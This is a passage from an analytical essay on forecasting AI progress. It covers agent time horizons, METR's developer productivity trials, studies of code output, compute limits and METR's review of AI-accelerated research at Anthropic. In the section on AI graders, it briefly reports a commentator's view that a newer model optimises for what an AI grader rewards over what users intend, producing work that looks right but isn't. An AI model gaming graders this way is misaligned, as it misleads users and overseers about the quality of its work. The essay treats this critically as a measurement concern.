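Naam then estimated the 80% horizons that the benchmarks would imply, using the rule that five ECI points match one doubling. The estimate for OpenAI was almost nine hours, 33 times its real horizon, and the estimate for Google was a little over six hours, 41 times its real horizon. He finds that the original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

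He also argues that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 predicts. This claim matters more to forecasters. If real and benchmark horizons both doubled every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues report, a 33-fold gap would keep real work about 18 months behind the benchmarks. If only the benchmark horizon grew that fast, the gap would keep growing.

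Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is consistent with Naam's general picture. It finds that the company's AI research has not sped up significantly from end to end, although agents are automating some components with people still involved. This does not confirm a nine-minute horizon, because agents with much longer horizons could also fail to speed up the whole process.

### How much of the gap comes from faster people

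METR had already acknowledged that staff at AI companies would be faster than the people it timed, and Naam allows that they could be up to ten times faster. He also credits the AI 2027 team with recognising that benchmark and real task times could differ greatly. But he objects that a tenfold difference in speed still leaves much of the gap unexplained. Dividing the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps by ten leaves gaps of about threefold and fourfold.

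The gap at 50% success is much smaller. Under the five-point rule, GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 28 hours, 13 times the 2.2 hours estimated from OpenAI's requests. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so faster people could explain the whole gap at 50%, even if models do no worse on real work than on benchmarks.

This explanation works only if OpenAI's time estimates describe its own researchers, but the September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. A task that takes an OpenAI engineer 20 minutes might take a skilled newcomer three hours, so it could fall into very different ranges depending on whom the estimator had in mind. If the estimates already describe newcomers, most of the gap remains and Naam's criticism is much stronger.

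OpenAI could check the estimates by timing its own staff and some outside engineers on a sample of the requests. Consistent errors would have less effect on the estimated growth rate, as ErnestScribbler found with METR's human times.

### Why the two horizons grow at different rates

The lines through OpenAI's figures give very different growth rates at different levels of success:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
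|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October line is shallower because agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks. Extending it back to tasks shorter than two hours, which neither measured range includes, gives an 80% horizon that has hardly grown. METR's own 80% horizons have the same weakness, and one of the method's main authors calls them "kind of an afterthought".

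The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small errors. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time would fall from 19 months to about six. The 50% horizon would barely change.

Giving both months the same slope, as in the version of METR's formula that best predicted held-out tasks, reduces this sensitivity. The 50% horizon then rises from 37 minutes to 2.5 hours and the 80% horizon from 7 minutes to 28. Both double every 3.5 months, which is almost exactly METR's benchmark rate. OpenAI's headline figures are too few to rule out a shared slope. Even if each of the four percentages came from 300 independent tasks, the difference between the March and October slopes would be smaller than its standard error.

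A comparison with OpenAI's internal version of the ECI gives a similar result. That index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which implies 1.9 doublings in seven months under the five-point rule. The real requests imply 1.4 doublings at 50% success with separate slopes and 2.0 with a shared slope. So at 50% success, real performance grew either a little more slowly than the benchmarks would suggest or about as fast.

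Naam's claim about growth could still be right at an 80% success rate. He worked from OpenAI's monthly results, which are better evidence for short tasks than a line extended back from long tasks. His estimate of 16 minutes matches the figure in the table, but only his includes an upward adjustment. Without it, his estimate would be lower than the table's, so agents probably fail more often on short tasks than the line predicts.

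June to October is a short time to detect a slowdown, though. At METR's rate, a horizon should grow about 2.2-fold in four months. The change of three percentage points described above moves the 80% horizon by a factor of 1.7, so a modest error in one month could hide most of the expected growth.

### Unclear requests and misjudged lengths

Some real requests are impossible or so vague that no one could be sure of satisfying them. METR tries to remove such tasks from its tests, but OpenAI's researchers make such requests as part of their work. These requests limit how high the success rate can go, even with better models.

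If one request in ten were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Correcting OpenAI's figures for this would raise October's 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 3 hours and its 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26 minutes. With the correction, the 80% horizon would double every nine months instead of every 19. Naam adjusts for the same problem and reports that uncertainty in the adjustment does not greatly change his conclusions.

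Someone measuring a model's ability should make this correction, which leaves out requests that no one could complete. But a research manager should include those requests, because her staff will keep making them, and an agent that asks a good question when a request is unclear is more useful to her than one that guesses.

Random errors in the time estimates also shorten the 80% horizon. When an estimator puts some long tasks in the short range and some short tasks in the long one, the measured success rates for the two ranges move closer together. If the true success rates were 60% on shorter tasks and 30% on longer ones, but a third of the tasks in each range belonged in the other, the measured rates would be 50% and 40%. The line through the measured rates gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, compared with about 99 minutes for the line through the true rates.

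Real errors may be smaller than that, and METR's human times contain errors too. But METR timed people on most of its tasks, so OpenAI's estimates are probably noisier. Some of the 33-fold gap could therefore come from noise flattening OpenAI's curve more than METR's.

### What researchers choose to delegate

Every model gets the same tasks on a benchmark, but researchers change what they ask agents to do as they learn what agents are capable of. OpenAI warned in November that part of the measured improvement may come from these changes.

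The September report contains a hint that this happened. Every kind of agent use grew between January and August, but OpenAI singled out technical help and the monitoring of training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. If agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring and 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models, raising monitoring's share of a mix of the two from a fifth to a half would lift the overall success rate from 36% to 52%, even if the agents did not improve.

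OpenAI measured that growth by the amount of text agents produced, so it may not match the change in the number of tasks. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a human doesn't remove the problem either, since a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour programming task fall into the same range.

Harder requests have the opposite effect, making the measured improvement smaller than the agents' actual improvement. OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, and their requests of a given length probably became harder too. Suppose agents improve from 30% to 60% on routine tasks and from 5% to 35% on unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar tasks grow from 10% to 60% of requests, overall success rises from 27.5% to 45%, a gain of only 17.5 points, even though the agents improved by 30 points on both kinds of task.

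Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was larger. The company could separate the two by saving a random sample of March's requests, with the files as they were then, and giving the same requests to October's agents. It could also publish success rates for a fixed mix of work. Either would make the growth rate much easier to interpret than another few months of the current figures would.

### How far to trust an AI grader

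OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded, and AI judges can badly overrate other models, as one did on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. This classifier has the advantage of looking for evidence of what happened, such as whether an experiment ran. Even so, TechRadar reports that agents' work at OpenAI can look complete but contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

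A judge that is equally lenient throughout would overstate success rates but not their improvement. If it wrongly passed a tenth of all failures, the true success rates on two-to-four-hour tasks would be 14% in March and 40% in October, a slightly larger gain than reported. The growth rate would be too high only if the judge became more lenient or if newer models got better at producing work that looks right but isn't.

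*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, gives some reason to worry about newer models. It describes Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, which may differ from what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression, and OpenAI released the model in November, after the period its data covers, so the concern matters more for the next set of figures. OpenAI could guard against the problem by having the researchers who made the requests grade a random sample of the results.

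### Why researchers use agents that often fail

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, even though a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success sounds too short for agents to be of much use. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's use would have cost more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. By mid-October, over two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at their busiest times, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

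The 50% horizon is a better guide to this kind of use than the 80% horizon, as long as a researcher can quickly spot the failures. The 80% horizon matters more for work that runs overnight unsupervised.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its research staff about what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In another internal poll, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. These are hypothetical choices by employees of the company that makes the agents.

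## Do higher scores lead to faster work and more output?

OpenAI's researchers value their agents highly, but the company's survey did not measure how much faster the researchers work with them. Measuring uplift means comparing the speed or output of similar work done with and without AI. Such comparisons suggest that AI now speeds up many programmers, but by much less than one would expect from benchmark scores or the growing volume of code.

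### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

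Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Without the coin flip, developers might have used AI mainly on the easy tasks, which would have made AI-assisted work look faster than it was. Because each task was defined in advance, producing longer code or splitting one job into several could not improve AI's measured result.

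| | Change in task time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80. Although they misjudged the effect of AI, they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

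The result of METR's trial is a good reason to be careful with surveys. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025 and that they claimed a 50% productivity gain. The engineers had better tools than the developers in METR's trial and the gain may be real, but we can't confirm it from their own estimates.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, and much of the knowledge needed to work on them was unwritten. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

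Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Becker and colleagues could not rule out that people who rely heavily on AI had declined to take part. The study also relied on developers to report their own working times. The size of the slowdown depends somewhat on the analysis, since the raw averages differed by 34% before adjusting for task difficulty. However, there was also a slowdown under other reasonable methods.

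It is less clear how far the result applies to other programmers. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and Becker and colleagues say that AI could still greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Earlier experiments with artificial tasks found speed-ups of 21% and, for writing a very basic web server, 56%. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) also notes that the effect can vary widely across developers, tasks and settings.

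The trial is still a clear example of a benchmark score that did not predict whether AI would speed up work. In METR's related test on real open-source tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, yet developers worked more slowly when they could use it and similar models.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. For those ten, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so the data are consistent with no effect in either group.

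METR considers these figures unreliable estimates of the true effect because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30 to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10%. If she submits only the nine, the measured saving is 10%. Across all ten tasks, AI would cut her total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%.

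The trial had other problems. One developer completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. Others ran agents in the background while doing something else, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. If an agent works for an hour and the developer spends 50 of those minutes on another job, the task arguably took her either ten minutes or an hour.

METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the data suggest newer models cause "material acceleration".

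The more cautious version seems better supported. The argument that the estimates are too low holds only if the people and tasks missing from the trial would have shown larger gains, but the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI was helping. People may also refuse to work without AI because it makes the work more pleasant. One developer compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

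METR is considering other designs. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also help, but those tasks would no longer be the developers' own work.

### How one faster step affects a whole job

Suppose a job takes 40 hours, half of it coding, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The coding falls from 20 hours to 2, so the whole job takes 22 hours and is 1.8 times as fast. In general:

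overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That part is 2× as fast | 10× as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 3.6× | 5× |

If AI speeds up only half of a job, the whole job can never become more than twice as fast, however quickly the models improve at that half. A model that can do more kinds of work can help much more, because it speeds up a larger share of the job. At ten times the speed, going from 50% to 80% of the job roughly doubles the overall speedup.

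The rest of the job can also get slower. If a developer spends four of the other 20 hours reviewing code, and the extra code doubles that to eight, the job takes 26 hours and gets done only 1.5 times as fast as before.

### From more code to more software

At one software company, extra work built up at the review stage. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers.

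By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Not all of this was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave about 1.14 and 1.18, neither significant at the usual 5% level. These may be too low, because they attribute some of the rapid growth of early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI.

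The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the estimated gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been zero. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers down on mature projects they knew well.

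Pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company dealt with this mostly by giving the work to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

Developers did not undo changes more often afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but counting undone changes would not detect code that works today but is hard to maintain. The company is also a favourable case, with unlimited access to AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for the industry.

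In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the process further, to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year could have been using AI privately.

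| Measure of output | Increase from autocomplete | Further increase from interactive agents | Total, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | About 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | About 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | About 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | About 50% |
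| Releases | 10% | 20% | About 30% |

Comparing the headline figures of 180% more commits and 30% more releases somewhat overstates how much of the gain is lost between commit and release. The release figure excludes autonomous agents, which cannot publish software themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140%. The release figure also covers only the minority of developers who had published releases in the weeks before they adopted AI.

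The averages also give equal weight to an occasional programmer who goes from one commit a week to two and a professional who goes from 50 to 100. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Some of the increase may not be due to AI, because people often adopt new tools as they start a busy period. Commits settled about 23% higher after developers adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software.

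These caveats affect the size of the gains more than the pattern, which appears for every kind of tool. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a different method and found an even larger gap between AI's share of code and its effect on output. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised the number of code contributions by only 3.6%.

Releasing more apps may not lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Ratings and downloads of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace where the researchers could track them. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

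The new apps may be worse, or they may be just as good but competing for the same limited attention. The data don't show which. They also cover little more than a year of agentic coding and leave out software that companies build for their own use. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports Demirer's advice that companies make teams smaller and move resources to the later stages of the work.

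### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa has tried to estimate how much more productive that makes a researcher, but his conclusion is his own and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI does not help with the other half. His simplest formula is:

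research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This is above the bottleneck arithmetic's limit of two because, in the formula, extra code can partly make up for other work. For instance, a researcher could run more experiments instead of thinking longer about which one to run.

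The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can make up for another. It is 0 if the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and 1 in the formula above. Kwa found that his answer barely changes across a wide range of elasticities. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write eight times as much of it only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free up a lot of time for everything else.

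Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that this argument is incomplete. They estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. If the same figure applied to code and other research work at Anthropic, Kwa's model would require coding to be about 270 times as fast as before, and Kwa considers a speed-up of more than 23 times implausible. Either research at Anthropic is much more flexible than ordinary software development, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

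METR's 2025 trial supports the second explanation. Developers who could use AI added about 1.8 times as many lines for each task (95% interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, the eightfold rise is equivalent to about a 4.4-fold rise, and Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 2.1. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the report on the trial, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that half of it might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6.

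The trial is also a rough test of the formula. Developers wrote about 1.5 times as much code per hour with AI, which by the formula should have made them 1.2 times as productive, but they completed tasks more slowly. The trial used early 2025 tools, however, and Kwa points out that much of Anthropic's growth in code came after AI was already writing most of it, so longer code probably can't explain all of the growth. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. I would put it lower, between 1.5 and 2.5, because the formula counts lines of code, which have been the least reliable measure of output in every study here.

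Even an accurate figure would describe only how much faster the researchers work. AI research also depends on computing power, so its overall pace would rise by less than the researchers' speed.

### A trial with laboratory novices

Biology has a similar gap between how well models score on tests and how much they help people do the work. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. Judging by these scores, a beginner using such a model would seem to have better advice than most experts could give.

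*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The study randomly gave each person access to either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and everyone then attempted a series of practical tasks. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

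So few people finished that this comparison could hardly have detected a moderate benefit. The individual tasks are more informative. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

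The trial therefore suggests a modest benefit but does not establish one. The evidence of uplift is much weaker than the benchmark scores seemed to indicate. A benchmark question already describes the problem, but a beginner in the lab has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model and carry out the advice by hand.

### Capability and adoption

Output across the economy also depends on how widely AI is used. Suppose AI makes the firms that use it 20% more productive and all firms are the same size. If 22% of them use it, average output per worker rises by 4.4%. Doubling the number of firms that use AI would raise output by as much as doubling the benefit to each firm.

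AI adoption has grown much more slowly than capability. The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At the ECI's recent rate of growth, the time horizon doubles nearly twice in eight months, so a forecast that use would double along with it would be far too high.

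The Census figures count a firm that uses a chatbot occasionally the same as one that has reorganised its work around agents, so they may miss growth in how heavily firms use AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that, among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

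Profits from AI may still have grown while the share stayed at 37%, because a company whose gains doubled would still count only once. Competition may also lead companies to pass some of the benefit on to customers through lower prices. The cost of AI also reduces profits. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, while output per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The flat share is therefore weak evidence about what the models can do, but it is a reason not to treat capability forecasts as profit forecasts.

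### What trials of older models can say about newer ones

Trials take months to run and report, so their results nearly always describe models that people have stopped using. GPT-5 came out as the laboratory trial was ending, and by the five-point rule, Astra's time horizon is about nine times as long as GPT-5's. Neither that trial nor the slowdown METR found in 2025 is a measure of what today's models do.

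Better models probably increase the productivity gain from using AI. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on the number of commits they made was fairly stable while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. There was no such rise among people who had adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model did not change.

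He and colleagues are less sure that the models were responsible. In their data, output grew as developers used AI more, and an imaginary model release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. In one analysis, the effect of adopting AI grew from 1.5 times after three months to 2 times after nine months. If practice matters that much, a short trial with beginners will underestimate what the model can do for experienced users.

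Neither study shows how much uplift a given amount of benchmark progress produces. The closest evidence comes from the ten developers who took part in both METR trials. AI increased task times by 19% for the whole group in the first trial, then cut them by 18% for the returning developers in the second. Between the trials, the best 50% time horizon grew from about one hour to more than five. But the tasks differed and the second estimate is biased, so this trend isn't a reliable basis for forecasts. The bottleneck arithmetic also implies that the gains will level off unless AI takes on more of the job.

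The reasons for the slowdown are more likely than its size to hold for newer models. Users still have to check work that might be wrong, and their impressions of speed may still be unreliable. Better models can reduce the time spent checking, but measuring that reduction requires a new trial.

Such a trial might not need anyone to give up AI. METR could randomly assign developers to the newest model or to one from a year earlier, and fewer of them would probably refuse. This would directly measure how much a known rise in benchmark scores speeds up real work, though not AI's total effect.

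## Will the doubling times hold?

Forecasters who extend a trend to 2028 usually assume that its doubling time will stay the same. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for the time horizon is 3.6 months. That could lengthen if companies can't get enough chips, electricity or money, or shorten if AI makes AI research much faster. The existing measurements fit both possibilities, so forecasters have to judge which is more likely from what is driving the progress.

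### Three curves through the same points

Suppose the best time horizon rises from 5 minutes to 320 minutes (5.3 hours) in two years. Three different kinds of curve can pass through both values:

| Curve | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve that levels off at 40 hours | 5 min | 42 min | 5.3 h | 23 h | 37 h |
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 5 min | 40 min | 5.3 h | 43 h | 341 h |
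| Each doubling takes 5% less time than the last | 5 min | 34 min | 5.3 h | 78 h | 2,235 h |

After one year the curves differ by at most 8 minutes, far too little to detect when individual horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two. After four years the horizons they predict range from about a working week to more than a working year.

The S-curve's ceiling is arbitrary. With a ceiling of 4,000 hours instead of 40, the S-curve would reach 315 hours in year 4 and look almost exponential. The fastest curve can't continue for long, because its doubling time shrinks so quickly that the horizon would be infinite after about seven and a half years.

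Todd describes a common argument for the fastest curve, which is that once an AI has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks, it should manage tasks of several months too. A commenter on his post objected that a junior developer who can add a major feature over several weeks still can't plan and guide a million-line project. The objection is convincing for work that depends on deciding what to build, but less so for long jobs made up of familiar steps.

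### Limits on compute

Training compute can't grow fivefold a year indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so growth would have to slow.

Electricity could become a limit too. Suppose a training run draws 100 megawatts, the compute used per run grows fivefold a year, and the work chips do per unit of energy doubles every two years. After four years, a run of the same length would draw about 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of 16 large nuclear reactors. A company could use less power by training for longer, but a run that took several years would produce an outdated model.

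AI chips also need fast memory to hold a model's parameters, and only a few manufacturers make it. If those manufacturers can't expand production quickly enough, buying more processors won't help.

Shortages usually raise prices before they stop growth. Todd reported in May 2026 that the price of compute had risen 30% in four months, after historically falling by about 30% a year. The increase could be an early sign of a shortage, but prices also rise when AI becomes more useful and companies will pay more to run it.

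In a 2025 study of how a compute slowdown would affect time horizons, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker found that compute and time horizons had both historically grown by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. *Long Tasks, Expert Developers, and the Work Between Benchmarks* (Becker, 2025) examines how much later AI would reach one-month tasks if compute growth slowed around 2028 and progress slowed in proportion. On that assumption, if the exponential growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

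The delay depends heavily on how fast the horizon is growing before the slowdown. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours in early 2026. A one-month task (167 working hours) is 5.4 doublings away. If we count from April 2026 and let the doubling time double in January 2028, the dates are:

| Doubling time before 2028 | Task length | Date without a slowdown | Date with a slowdown |
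|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | One month | May 2029 | October 2030 |
| 3.6 months | One month | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| 3.6 months | One year (2,000 hours) | December 2028 | November 2029 |

At the faster rate, AI can do one-month tasks before the slowdown starts. A compute shortage would therefore delay such AI by years only if the horizon grows slowly before 2028, or if the shortage comes sooner or is more severe.

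The assumption of proportional growth is also uncertain. If two quantities both grow exponentially for years, the data can't show whether one causes the other. Since 2024, the time horizon has grown about tenfold a year while frontier compute has grown about fivefold, so the old ratio no longer holds. Becker notes that the relevant measure of compute could be research spending, experiment compute or training compute, and these may not slow down together. The assumption also excludes the possibility that AI speeds up research without extra compute.

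### Did reinforcement learning give a temporary boost?

*METR Time Horizons* argues that progress sped up in 2024 because companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, starting from a very small share of training compute. If total compute grows fivefold a year and reinforcement learning's share rises from 0.5% to 5% in one year and to 50% in the next, compute for reinforcement learning grows 50-fold each year. After that, its share can at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total compute.

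The post's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to one doubling every seven months. AI would then stay about two years ahead of the old trend, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave the horizon about ten times as long as two years at the old rate would.

The evidence so far is mixed. A commenter observed that the 80% horizon had already returned to its earlier slope in 2025, after OpenAI's o3. But METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, which shows no return to seven months. If METR calculated that rate over several years, a slowdown in the past few months would barely affect it, so 2027 will be a better test.

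### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, after its 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR published the most detailed evidence of a further speed-up. It measured progress mainly with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

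dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the new trend at 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before. If five points matched one doubling on this index as well, the time horizon would have gone from doubling every four months to doubling every two. Nobody has shown that the rule holds at the new rate, and AECI probably contains more coding tasks than the public index, so this is a weak reason to replace METR's measured 3.6 months.

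The result depends partly on models the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. thezvi reports that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He says with only the public models, one could still argue that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate.

dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. The difference matters for forecasts. If a larger training run caused a jump, extending the jump as part of the slope would predict too much progress. Todd had noted in May that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested a model about five times as large.

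To find out why scores started rising faster, METR examined data on compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 staff. It was confident that training compute was not responsible, because compute had kept growing but no faster than before.

METR's researchers estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, a figure that Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* describes as subjective. They also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR's interviewees said AI mainly helped by assisting people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

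### What outsiders can't check

METR's full report was about 100 pages long, but the public version lacks most of the key evidence. Xataka lists some of what is missing:

- estimates of how much training had sped up
- the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms
- forecasts for future models
- the analysis of several possible bottlenecks

An outsider would need most of this to check the 80%. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment.

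One reason to give that judgment some weight is that METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The article also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

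METR (2026) had earlier made similar criticisms of Anthropic's February risk report, finding that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. In a separate METR (2026) survey, people reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in the value of their work. Part of the reported 12-fold gain could likewise come from doing less valuable work faster.

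Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a way to judge such figures. A true fourfold gain would mean that giving staff AI was as valuable to Anthropic as having them work four times as fast without it, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. According to the post, it is very unlikely that AI had reached that level with Mythos.

### How much uplift a doubling would need

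Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. Overall progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She estimates that they have to improve two to three times as fast.

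Better algorithms come from both researchers' labour and the compute they use for experiments. If the two matter equally, the simplest formula is:

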